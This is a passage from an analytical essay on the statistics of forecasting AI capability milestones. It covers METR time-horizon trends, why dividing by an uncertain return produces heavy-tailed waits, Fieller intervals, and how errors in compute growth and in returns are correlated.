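Only the slope error depends on the gap being forecast, and it grows in proportion to that gap. The next table compares two errors, assuming that the horizon appears to double every 7 months. In the first, the measured horizon is twice the true one. In the second, the return is 20% lower than the forecaster thinks, which makes T 25% longer.

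| Gap (doublings) | Expected wait (months) | Delay if the horizon is half as long | Delay if r is 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 28 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 56 | 7 | 14 |
| 16 | 112 | 7 | 28 |

Kwa and colleagues also trust the slope more than any one model's horizon, because models share most of their level errors. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. If the test suite happens to contain unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon comes out too short, which lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, correcting them would move the projected date later by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years. In January 2026, METR called the long-run slope and the extrapolated date of a one-month horizon the most important results of that work, ahead of any single model's horizon.

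Errors that depend on task length do change the slope of the trend line, and the evidence conflicts on whether the lengths of long tasks are overestimated or underestimated. METR's later analysis suggests that they are probably overestimated. Kwa and colleagues suspected the opposite, because they averaged only the successful human attempts, and the failure rate on longer tasks was often above half. If long tasks take longer than their rated lengths, the best models' estimated horizons are too short and progress has been faster than the trend line shows. Most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so METR cannot easily settle the question.

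Level errors are also larger than the o1 example suggests. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans 3.5 doublings, or about two years of progress at 7 months per doubling.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the analysis. METR (2026) refitted the results with about a dozen success curves and found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Excluding the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

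The largest differences come from what the horizon represents. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a few real software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and that AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. A horizon measured in maintainers' hours would therefore be much shorter. In METR's follow-up work, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

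| Change in the starting level | Effect on the horizon | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Different success curve | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 4 months |
| Private tasks only, Opus 4.6 | 40% shorter | 5 months |
| Maintainers' hours instead of contractors' | 5 to 18 times shorter | 16 to 29 months |
| Visual computer use instead of software | 40 to 100 times shorter | 37 to 47 months |

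The delays are illustrative and assume that the horizon doubles equally fast in every case. The last two rows matter only to a forecaster whose milestone involves that kind of work.

Whether error in the slope or the level matters more depends on how far away the milestone is. If the level has a standard deviation of b doublings and the slope a log standard deviation of s, they contribute equally when the gap G is b / s. A 95% interval of a factor of two either way, which METR describes as typical in the past, corresponds to a b of about 0.5. The slope error is then larger beyond about 2 doublings if s is 0.27, and beyond about 6 if s is 0.09, the sampling error in the historical doubling time. The gap of 8 doublings in the o1 example exceeds both thresholds, but the gap of 3.4 doublings from 16 hours to a month is between them. Over that shorter gap, the level is now the larger source of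 error for a forecast that assumes the historical trend will continue, while r is still the larger source for one built from measured returns.

The gap may not be a simple count of doublings. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, which better predicted success on tasks left out of the fit. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

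METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer ones would continue the straight line. If the stretch from 16 to 167 hours were 30% harder than its 3.4 doublings suggest, the wait would be 30% longer, just as if r were 23% lower. It could equally be another flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted an ability score that does not convert difficulty back into human time, it followed METR's original trend almost exactly.

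The starting point is also getting old. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A forecaster in December 2026 can project from the May measurement or estimate how much the horizon has grown since then, but that estimate is subject to the same slope error because it has to come from the same trend.

### METR's resampling of the one-month date

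Kwa and colleagues also tested how far noise in their data could shift the projected date of a one-month (167-hour) horizon. For each source of noise, they randomly altered the data 10,000 times, refitted the trend and recorded when it reached that horizon. They resampled the tasks, the individual runs and the models. They also varied the task weighting and the regularization, a penalty that discourages steep success curves, and multiplied task lengths by random factors to mimic the scatter in human completion times.

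The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper's discussion gives the interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the introduction extends it to mid-2031. The interval is narrow because almost none of the refitted trends had a doubling time much longer than 8 months. Fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models moved the date much earlier, with half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that version because it rests on only seven models.

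Resampling measures how precisely the data determine a straight trend on these tasks. It leaves out future changes in the trend and the possibility that performance on the tasks does not carry over to real work. Real work often lacks automatic scoring and involves other people, limited resources and a changing environment. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to the two omitted factors. They add that systematic biases and alternative methods may also matter more than the noise they tested.

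The choice of period can change the projected date considerably. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend in their capability scores to bend once, the best fit had a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The gap of 1.65 units would take 4.7 years at the earlier pace and 2.4 years at the later one. Both fall outside the range of 2.5 to 3.7 years implied by the interval around a single straight line. The evidence for the break is only suggestive, because the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

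Uncertainty about the shape of the trend also widens the range of projected dates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four growth curves to METR's results and found that they described the past equally well. The 95% interval for the date when the horizon reaches 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033 if the logarithm of the horizon grows linearly, and from July 2028 to March 2032 if it follows a quadratic curve. A forecaster who cannot choose between these two curves faces a range of more than five years, although each interval alone spans less than four.

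## Why do small returns produce a heavy tail of late dates?

The wait is G × D / r, so a return r one-tenth as large as expected makes the wait ten times as long. The very late dates in a forecast come from the probability the forecaster gives to returns near zero. If that probability shrinks too slowly as r approaches zero, the forecast has a heavy tail. The median wait may then look ordinary even though the mean is infinite.

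### From the density near zero to the tail

Suppose the forecaster knows G and D exactly, and measures time in units that make G × D equal 1, so that W = 1/r. Let f(r) be the probability density of the return. The wait exceeds x only if r lies between 0 and 1/x. For large x this is a narrow strip beside zero, where the density hardly changes, so its probability is roughly its height times its width:

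P(W > x) ≈ f(0) / x

If f(0) is positive, doubling x only halves the chance of waiting longer than x, so P(W > x) falls in proportion to 1/x. The mean wait is the area under this curve, and the area under 1/x between two points is the logarithm of their ratio. The range from 100 to 1,000 years therefore adds as much to the mean as the range from 1,000 to 10,000 years. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite.

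The simplest example is a return equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The median wait is 2, the chance of a wait above 100 is 1%, and the mean is infinite.

The density may also fall to zero as r does. If it behaves like c × r^(a−1) near zero, for some constants c and a, then adding it up from 0 to 1/x gives

P(W > x) ≈ (c / a) × x^(−a)

The tail is thinner when a is larger. The mean of W^k is finite only if k is less than a, so the wait W has a finite mean only if a is above 1 and a finite variance only if a is above 2.

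| Density of r near zero | Example | Mean wait | Variance of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive at zero (a = 1) | Uniform from zero, or a normal curve cut off at zero | Infinite | Infinite |
| Rises from zero in a straight line (a = 2) | Triangular from zero | Finite | Infinite |
| Falls faster than any power of r | Lognormal | Finite | Finite |
| Zero below some positive minimum | Uniform from 0.1 to 0.9 | Finite | Finite |

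The same problem arises in transport economics. Economists estimate what travellers would pay to save time by dividing the weight they give to travel time by the weight they give to cost. In *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, Daly, Hess and Train (2012) proved a general test for whether the mean and other moments of such a ratio are finite. The test depends on how the density of the cost weight behaves near zero, and several commonly used distributions fail it. For example, truncating a normal distribution at zero, a popular way to rule out negative values, still leaves the mean of the ratio infinite.

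They also showed that simulation can hide an infinite mean. They fixed the time weight, drew ten million cost weights from a distribution and averaged the resulting values of time, then repeated this ten times. With a uniform distribution starting at zero, the true mean is infinite, but the simulated means averaged about £60 an hour, with a standard deviation of £14 between runs. The median was £6.00 in every run. With a triangular distribution, for which the mean value of time is finite, the simulated mean was £8.32 and varied little between runs.

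A forecaster who simulates thousands of timelines can make the same mistake, because the average of a finite list of waits is always finite. Discarding the extreme draws doesn't help much. When Daly and colleagues did this with a normal distribution, the mean settled at about £7.20, but the variance fell from 1,955 with 1% of draws removed to 171 with 10% removed. The percentiles, by contrast, always exist and were stable from run to run.

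### Ratios of normal variables

When the gap is uncertain too, the wait is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. Statisticians have studied such ratios for about a century. The best-known case divides one normal variable by another, both independent and centred on zero. The result follows the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails:

density = 1 / (π × (1 + t²))

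The Cauchy distribution has no mean or variance. The average of many independent Cauchy values has exactly the same distribution as a single one (Franz, 2007, *Ratios*), so averaging doesn't reduce the spread.

A forecaster's gap and return are not centred on zero, but their ratio still has the same tail shape. *Ratios of Normal Variables* (Marsaglia, 2006) shows that shifting and rescaling turns any ratio of jointly normal variables into (a + x) / (b + y), where x and y are independent standard normals and a and b are constants. The density of this ratio is the Cauchy density multiplied by a factor that levels off at a positive constant for large values. *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (Caginalp and Caginalp, 2018) proves that the density falls as 1/t² for large t, whatever the means and variances, and for every correlation except exactly 1. The probability of exceeding t therefore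 falls only as 1/t, as in the derivation above.

Marsaglia became interested in the problem in the early 1960s through a medical application, in which the estimated life span of red blood cells depended on where a fitted line crossed an axis. Forecasters likewise estimate a milestone's date from where a fitted capability trend reaches a target level. If capability is α + β × time, it reaches a target y at time (y − α) / β, so the estimated slope is in the denominator.

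### How much the choice of curve matters

The exponent describes only the shape of the tail. The probability in the tail depends on the error in r and on the curve the forecaster chooses for r. The next table gives illustrative calculations of the chance that the wait exceeds three times its median, which happens when r is positive but less than a third of its median. CV is again the coefficient of variation of r. For the normal curve, the central wait is the one implied by the mean return.

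| Distribution of r | CV 0.2 | CV 0.27 | CV 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.04% | 0.7% | 6.8%, plus 2.3% for r below zero |
| Gamma | 0.0002% | 0.03% | 3.6% |
| Lognormal | Below 0.00001% | 0.002% | 1.0% |

The gamma distribution allows only positive values, and its density near zero is proportional to a power of r. At a CV of 0.5, its shape parameter a is 4, so the wait has a finite mean and variance. The three curves differ more at longer waits. At the same CV, the chance of waiting at least ten times the central value is 1.3% with the normal curve, 0.06% with the gamma and about one in two million with the lognormal.

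The infinite mean may be an artefact of the normal curve. Nobody thinks the return could be a billionth of its estimated value, and a normal curve allows it only because it extends forever. Marsaglia argues more generally that the denominator of a ratio often stays well away from zero in practice. If it never falls more than four standard deviations below its mean, the ratio has "practical" moments whenever that mean is more than four standard deviations above zero, which is a CV below 0.25. For example, *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio* (2024) reports that Hake's ratio, a measure of effect size, has no finite moments in theory, but its distribution is typically close to a normal curve with real data.

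The objection is right when returns are well measured. The figures here assume a median wait of 5 years and a normal r, and they count any wait above a cap as equal to the cap, which makes the mean finite. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 10,000 years adds less than an hour to the mean at a CV of 0.2, about a week at 0.27, and about 15 months at 0.5. A forecaster can't dismiss a CV of 0.5, because the spread between model families is poorly known.

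Marsaglia's rule for when the ratio itself is approximately normal also does not apply to most forecasts. It requires a numerator so imprecise that its mean is less than about two and a half times its standard deviation (after the rescaling). A forecaster who knows the gap to within 10% has a much more precise numerator, so the wait remains skewed even when r is well measured.

A lognormal curve gives a finite mean, but the data do not establish that it is the correct curve. The lowest of the three LLaMA slopes, 0.12, is 72% of their average. A wait more than three times the central value requires a return below a third of the average, where there are no measurements. The 6.8% and 1.0% in the table are therefore both extrapolations, and they differ because of the choice of curve. A forecaster who uses a lognormal assumes that returns near zero are extremely unlikely. This may be reasonable,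 since compute has raised capability in every family that researchers have measured, but the forecaster should state the assumption.

A minimum value for r would also make every moment finite. Daly and colleagues include this among their remedies, but note that critics may find a preset bound arbitrary. They suggest estimating the bound from the data where possible, though three slopes provide little data for this. The choice of bound can matter a great deal, as the earlier examples of uniform returns centred on 0.5 showed. They also suggest specifying a distribution for the ratio directly, which for AI forecasts means putting the uncertainty on the capability doubling time T instead of on r.

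### Flat on the doubling time or flat on the growth rate

A forecaster with little evidence might treat all doubling times T in some range as equally likely, or might do the same with growth rates. These are different assumptions because the growth rate is 1/T, so a flat density for the growth rate becomes a density for T that falls as 1/T².

Suppose everyone agrees only that capability doubles every 4 to 16 months. In the last column of the table, the upper limit is 160 months instead.

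| Quantity with a flat distribution | Median T | Chance that T exceeds 12 months | Median T with a 160-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 10 months | 33% | 82 months |
| Logarithm of either | 8 months | 21% | 25 months |
| Growth rate | 6.4 months | 11% | 7.8 months |

Going from a 16-hour to a one-month time horizon takes 3.4 doublings, so the first set of medians gives waits of 34, 27 and 22 months, all from the same stated range. With the higher limit, the results from the flat distribution on doubling times depend mostly on the limit. The results from the flat distribution on growth rates barely change, because doubling times from 16 to 160 months cover only a small band of growth rates. Without any upper limit, a flat distribution on the growth rate still gives a median T of 8 months, but the mean is infinite, as derived earlier. A flat distribution on the doubling time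 is then no longer a probability distribution, because its total probability would be infinite.

Measuring the returns does not necessarily remove the heavy tail. Astronomers have studied a closely related problem, because they infer a star's distance from its parallax, the small shift in its apparent position as the Earth orbits the Sun. Distance is 1 divided by parallax, and the measured parallax has a roughly normal error. *Estimating distances from parallaxes* (Bailer-Jones, 2015) gives an example in which the naive distance is 10 parsecs and the standard error is 20% of the parallax. Moving the parallax two standard errors up or down gives distances of 7.1 and 16.7 parsecs. If the standard error is 50%, the upper distance is infinite.

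Bailer-Jones then combined a normal measurement with a flat prior on distance, where a prior is the distribution assumed before seeing the measurement. Very distant stars all have parallaxes close to zero, so a given measurement is about equally likely for a star at 10,000 parsecs and one at a million. The flat prior gives these far distances infinite total weight, and the measurement scales that weight down but leaves it infinite, so the result has no mean, median or percentiles. Similarly, in forecasting, a measured growth rate can make doubling times of 100 and 1,000 years both very improbable, but it barely distinguishes between them. The data therefore determine how much probability is in the tail, but how fast the tail falls depends on the prior.

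Bailer-Jones simulated a million stars at each of 100 levels of error and found that the spread of the naive estimate, 1/parallax, grew sharply once the parallax error passed about 20%. Cutting the flat prior off at a maximum distance still left large errors. In a simulated catalogue of a billion stars, *Estimating distances from parallaxes. II. Performance of Bayesian distance estimators* (2016) found that priors assuming a uniform spread of stars, in distance or in space, gave typical distance errors far above 100% once the parallax error exceeded 10%.

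Priors that fall smoothly towards zero at large distances did better, but how fast they should fall is less settled. Bailer-Jones recommends such a prior in general, and the follow-up favours one in which the density of stars decreases exponentially. Ghosh, Chatterjee and Datta (2024), in *The Curious Problem of the Normal Inverse Mean*, found that priors with heavier, power-law tails gave more reliable distances when the errors were large, though these priors only delayed the breakdown. They recommend priors that keep the same form when one takes the reciprocal. With such a prior, forecasters could describe either the doubling time or the growth rate and get the same answer. The lognormal has this property, as does a flat distribution on the logarithm.

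The analogy is limited because astronomers know a good deal about how stars are spread through the Galaxy and can use it to choose a prior, whereas AI forecasters have no comparable data on returns. Forecasters should at least try several priors and report how much the late percentiles change.

### Can the data rule out a return of zero?

Fieller's interval, which the statistician Edgar Fieller published in 1940, avoids choosing a prior. It gives a confidence interval for the ratio of two averages, y at the top and x at the bottom. Take a candidate value R for the ratio. If R is correct, y − R × x should be zero apart from sampling error. The method keeps every R for which

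(y − R × x)² ≤ t² × (variance of y − 2R × covariance + R² × variance of x)

where t is the usual multiplier for the chosen confidence level. Franz explains that the values that pass can form an ordinary interval, everything except a middle stretch, or the whole number line. The interval is bounded exactly when the denominator's own confidence interval excludes zero. If it includes zero, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. As *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) notes, many people find these unbounded sets counter-intuitive, which may explain why they seldom use the method.

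The three within-family slopes from Ho and colleagues, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, provide a small illustration. Their average is 0.167 and its standard error is 0.024. With three values, t is 4.30 for 95% confidence and 9.92 for 99%, so the intervals for the average slope are

95%: 0.167 ± 0.103, or 0.06 to 0.27

99%: 0.167 ± 0.239, or −0.07 to 0.41

If the forecaster knows the numerator exactly, Fieller's method means taking reciprocals of the ends of the slope's confidence interval. The next table shows the result for a wait that would be 5 years at the average slope, alongside the results of three other methods.

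| Method | 95% interval (years) | 99% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fieller | 3.1 to 13.2 | 2.1 upwards, with no latest date |
| Delta method | 1.9 to 8.1 | −2.2 to 12.2 |
| Normal errors in the logarithm of the slope | 2.6 to 10.0 | 1.1 to 24.0 |
| Simple bootstrap | 4.2 to 6.9 | 4.2 to 6.9 |

At 95% confidence, Fieller's interval is bounded but lopsided, with 8.2 years on the late side and 1.9 on the early side. Above about 98% confidence, it has no latest date. The first-order delta method gives a symmetrical interval that lies partly in the past. The bootstrap repeatedly draws three slopes from the original three, with repeats allowed, so the average slope can't fall below 0.12 and the wait can't exceed 6.9 years.

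The bootstrap's bounded interval is a reason for caution. Franz cites a theorem that if a method can never produce an unbounded interval for a ratio, its actual coverage can fall arbitrarily far below its stated confidence level, unless the denominator is guaranteed to stay away from zero. Reporting an interval only when it is bounded has the same defect. The problem is much milder for forecasts that extend the historical time-horizon trend, as Kwa and colleagues do in their resampling, because the sampling error in that trend's slope is only about 9%.

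These intervals assume that the three families are a random sample from a normal population of families, which is doubtful because Meta trained all three. They also apply only to the average slope, and for the slope of one new family, even the 95% interval includes zero. But adding just one more family, Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15, narrows the 99% interval to between 0.06 and 0.26, and the latest date reappears at just under 14 years.

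The third row of the table has a latest date at every confidence level because taking the logarithm of a slope requires the slope to be positive. The lognormal forecasts above make the same assumption. Without it, the range here would have no upper limit instead of ending at 24 years.

### A published estimate that divides by the return

Ho and colleagues' own estimate of algorithmic progress shows how much a small denominator can matter. In their equation, capability = k ln(compute) + b, better algorithms raise b. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach last year's capability with a logarithm of compute that is lower by Δb / k. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of

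exp(Δb / k)

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly Δb | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The rounded inputs give about 28-fold in the last row instead of the published 20. Averaging the slopes first gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year, but the full range across the three families is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues attribute much of this range to uncertainty in k.

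A low k raises the estimate in two ways: it shrinks the denominator, and it increases Δb, because if less of the past growth in capability came from compute, more must have come from algorithms. But Δb varies only by a factor of 1.5 between the families, while the yearly fall in compute varies by a factor of 5. The exponential also makes the tail much heavier than that of an ordinary reciprocal. If k has a positive density at zero, the probability that the factor exceeds x falls only as 1/ln(x). A yearly improvement of more than ten-thousandfold would then be half as likely as one of more than a hundredfold.

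A more precise estimate of k narrows the range but can be biased. Using the slope of 0.22 fitted to all models, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 2.7-fold a year, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.5. That slope is too high for the return to compute with algorithms held fixed, so the estimate understates the rate of algorithmic progress.

They also tried to avoid using k by finding models of similar capability and measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach that capability fell. These estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and they considered the method unreliable. Part of the problem is that this method also divides by a number that can be small, the time between releases. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated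 to a year, that difference would imply a 5^12-fold, or 244 million-fold, improvement.

### Long waits and milestones that never arrive

With a heavy tail, the chance of waiting longer than x falls slowly as x grows, but it still falls to zero. Every simulated timeline therefore reaches the milestone eventually, even when the mean wait is infinite. If there is a real probability of never reaching the milestone, the chance of waiting longer than x levels off at that probability instead. This can happen if extra compute stops adding capability, or if capability has a ceiling below the milestone.

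At a CV of 0.5, a normal curve puts 2.3% of the probability on negative returns, and the formula then gives a negative wait, as if the milestone lay in the past. If a simulation keeps these negative waits, they can cancel out very long ones in the average. In Daly and colleagues' simulations with a normal distribution, the average value of time was £1.88, well below the median of £5.60, although the distribution of that value has no mean. A forecaster shouldn't automatically relabel the 2.3% as "never" either, because it is a by-product of the curve and would change with a different curve that fitted the data equally well.

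Noise sometimes makes a star's measured parallax negative, although no star has a negative distance. The guide to parallaxes in *Gaia Data Release 2* (2018), a catalogue from the Gaia satellite, lists having to discard such measurements as a drawback of calculating distance as one divided by parallax. A slope estimated at or below zero could likewise be a noisy measurement of a small positive return. A forecaster who is sure that the return is positive should keep the measurement and use a distribution for the return that allows only positive values. One who thinks the return may be zero should give that possibility its own probability, based on reasons for expecting progress to stop.

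The 99% Fieller interval above has no latest date because three slopes are not enough to rule out zero at that confidence level. An unbounded interval like this doesn't give a probability of "never", so it doesn't imply a 1% chance that more compute adds nothing.

When the tail is heavy, forecasters should report percentiles and the chance of arrival by particular years, since these exist even when the mean does not. Someone who needs an average can cap the wait and state the cap, or average a bounded quantity, such as the discounted value of a benefit that begins when the milestone arrives. Showing the late percentiles under at least two distributions for r also helps.

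When there is a real chance that a milestone will never arrive, forecasters should state that chance separately and say that their percentiles assume arrival. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives, and otherwise expects it in 5 years, with an 80% range of 3.4 to 7.3 years. Over all outcomes, the median is only slightly later, at 5.2 years, but there is no 90th percentile, because the chance that the milestone has arrived stays below 90% at every date. If the forecaster published only the range, readers would think the milestone had a 90% chance of arriving within 7.3 years, when the chance is 81%.

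## What if errors in returns and in compute growth are correlated?

The earlier range of 3.4 to 7.3 years, around a median of 5, is based on the assumption that errors in the return and in compute growth are independent, but they are often correlated. Forecasters tend to calculate both numbers from the same data, so the errors partly offset each other and the range of dates narrows. Spending on compute also rises and falls with returns, which widens the range.

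### The covariance term

Write the wait as W = G / (g × r) and suppose the forecaster knows the gap G exactly. Then

Var(ln W) = Var(ln g) + Var(ln r) + 2 × Cov(ln g, ln r)

The covariance equals ρ × s_g × s_r, where s_g and s_r are the standard deviations of the logarithms of compute growth and the return, and ρ is the correlation between those logarithms. If ρ is positive, a forecaster who has overestimated compute growth has probably overestimated the return too, and both errors make the projected date too early. If ρ is negative, the two errors tend to shift the date in opposite directions.

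The next table applies this to the earlier example, with log standard deviations of 0.27 for r and 0.12 for g. Assuming the logarithms follow a bell curve, the median stays at 5 years in every row.

| Correlation between g and r | Log standard deviation of W | 80% range (years) | Width (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.15 | 4.1 to 6.1 | 1.9 |
| −0.5 | 0.23 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 3.4 to 7.3 | 3.9 |
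| +0.5 | 0.35 | 3.2 to 7.8 | 4.6 |
| +1 | 0.39 | 3.0 to 8.2 | 5.2 |

The last row ends at 8.2 years, the same figure produced earlier by combining a pessimistic return with a pessimistic compute doubling time. That shortcut gives the right 90th percentile only if poor returns and slow compute growth always occur together.

With these standard deviations, a correlation of 0.5 means that when the return is 10% below expectations, compute growth is on average only about 2% below.

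Varying one input at a time can mislead when the inputs are correlated. At a correlation of −0.5, fixing g at its central value and varying only r gives a range of 3.5 to 7.1 years. Varying both gives a narrower range, 3.7 to 6.8 years, because errors in g tend to offset some of the errors in r.

The sign flips for a forecaster who works with the compute doubling time D instead of the growth rate g. Since D = 1/g, ln D is −ln g, and the formula becomes

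Var(ln W) = Var(ln D) + Var(ln r) − 2 × Cov(ln D, ln r)

When compute growth is expressed as a doubling time, a positive correlation narrows the range and a negative one widens it. A modeller who takes a correlation of −0.5 from an analysis of growth rates and applies it to doubling times without reversing its sign will get a range of 3.2 to 7.8 years instead of 3.7 to 6.8.

Errors in the gap can also be correlated with errors in the return. If METR has overestimated the newest model's time horizon, the gap to the milestone looks too small, and the capability trend looks too steep, which makes the return look too high. Both errors make the projected date too early, so a calculation that treats them as independent gives too narrow a range.

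### When compute cancels out

Shared data matter most for a forecaster who uses the trend return. Write h for past capability growth, in doublings a year. The trend return is h divided by past compute growth, so the wait is

W = G / (future compute growth × h / past compute growth)

If compute keeps growing at its past rate, the two compute terms cancel and leave W = G / h. The forecast then extrapolates the capability trend, and the estimate of compute growth doesn't affect the date. An analyst who overstates past compute growth by 10% understates the return by about 9%, so the product of the two is unchanged.

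Whitfill and colleagues forecast with the same relationship:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Compute is in the equation so that the method can show what happens if compute growth slows. If it doesn't slow, the method gives the ordinary time-horizon trend.

A simulation that draws r and g independently loses the cancellation. For illustration, take log standard deviations of 0.09 for past capability growth and 0.12 for past compute growth, with independent errors. The return is the ratio of the two, so its log standard deviation is

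√(0.09² + 0.12²) = 0.15

and its correlation with compute growth is −0.12 / 0.15, or −0.8. With this correlation included, the wait has a log standard deviation of 0.09, the same as the capability trend. Around a median of 5 years, the 80% range is 4.5 to 5.6 years. Without the correlation, the log standard deviation is 0.19 and the range is 3.9 to 6.4 years, more than twice as wide. The independent simulation has counted the error in compute growth twice, when it should not have counted it at all.

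Labour economists call a similar problem division bias. They often calculate an hourly wage by dividing earnings by hours worked. If someone overstates their hours, their calculated wage is too low, and a negative relationship between wages and hours appears in the data even if none exists.

The fixed-algorithm return also cancels out if the forecaster infers algorithmic progress from the capability trend. Effective compute must then have grown at a rate of h / r to produce the observed progress, and multiplying by r gives back h. So the wide spread of returns between model families, which dominated the earlier variance calculation, has no effect on the forecast date as long as compute and algorithms both continue on trend. The spread matters if either one departs from its trend, or if the forecaster estimates algorithmic progress from separate data.

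Cancellation removes errors in measuring the past, but the future may still differ from it. Let m be future compute growth divided by past compute growth, and u the future trend return divided by the past one. The wait is then

W = G / (h × u × m)

If the forecaster defines future compute growth as a multiple of past compute growth, the error in measuring past growth cancels out completely. The remaining uncertainty is about the capability trend and about how much the return per doubling and compute growth will change.

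Errors cancel only partly when the past and future compute figures come from different sources. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's past research spending, then converted dollars into FLOP, partly by guessing which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. For the future, they took OpenAI's spending projections and assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate. An error in that rate affects both the past and future compute figures.

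Suppose spending has been doubling 1.5 times a year and FLOP per dollar 0.5 times, for a total of 2 compute doublings a year. If spending keeps growing at that rate, an error in the estimated growth of FLOP per dollar cancels out. If spending growth falls to 0.5 doublings a year, total compute growth falls to 1 doubling a year, half its past rate. A forecaster who thinks FLOP per dollar doubles 0.6 times a year would calculate that compute growth falls to 1.1 / 2.1, or 52%, of its past rate, and would project a wait about 5% too short.

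The estimates of returns and of compute growth must also refer to the same kind of compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for training runs and for experiments grows at the same rate, and they derive a correction in an appendix for when it doesn't. With their figures for OpenAI and the estimate that 90% of its 2024 research compute went to experiments, the correction is small. If total research compute doubles twice a year and training compute grows 0.2 doublings a year faster than experimental compute, horizon growth is about 4% higher than the simple equation implies.

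### Do good returns attract more compute?

The investment link concerns the future. If extra compute turns out to add a lot of capability, AI companies can sell more, which gives them and their investors a reason to buy more compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an economic feedback loop, in which capability raises output and output pays for compute. They think the loop obviously operates within individual AI companies, where a growing business can afford more chips, but they leave it out of their main calibration, partly because they expect such loops to be slower than those within AI research. The loop's strength depends on how much output responds to capability, which they say researchers still have to estimate.

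OpenAI's finances fit this description. Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that its compute capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion, so both roughly tripled each year. Friar described a cycle in which compute improves the models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute.

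Three yearly figures from one company can't show whether revenue drove compute or compute drove revenue. Friar believed that more compute would have brought in customers faster, so the pattern could exist because compute limited revenue, even if revenue had little effect on compute. OpenAI's stated investment policy is more direct evidence of whether returns affect compute spending. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, published in September, Friar (2026) wrote that OpenAI judges each investment partly on whether the returns justify the capital.

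The feedback loop could also slow compute growth. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies may sharply reduce their investment in scaling if it fails to produce revenue. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow substantially. The report puts the computing cost of current frontier training runs at about $500 million each and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation, so continuing to scale will get more expensive.

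Investors showed some of this caution in late 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, planned to invest up to $828 billion that year. In the third quarter, all but Microsoft spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. The Nasdaq fell 2.9% on 30 October, partly because of this spending. Companies that can't pay for data centres from their own cash have to borrow or raise money, so investors' opinions about returns have more influence over compute growth.

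Kitson (2026) reported in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled they would keep investing in data centres and chips despite the sell-off. The sell-off is therefore evidence that investors worry about returns, but not yet that their worries slow compute growth.

Compute growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to returns. In *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, Stanciuc (2026) linked a 4.4% fall in the S&P 500 in early November to midterm voters' support for limits on data centres. Such limits would reduce compute growth whether a doubling of compute added a lot of capability or a little. If most of the uncertainty about future compute came from politics and electricity supply, errors in compute growth and in returns would be almost uncorrelated.

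Low returns might even increase spending for a while. A company that needs a certain improvement to keep up with its competitors has to buy more compute when each doubling brings less. Investors also respond to profits, which a longer time horizon does not guarantee, because customers might pay little for extra capability or competition might push prices down. The correlation is probably positive over several years, but none of this evidence is enough to estimate its size.

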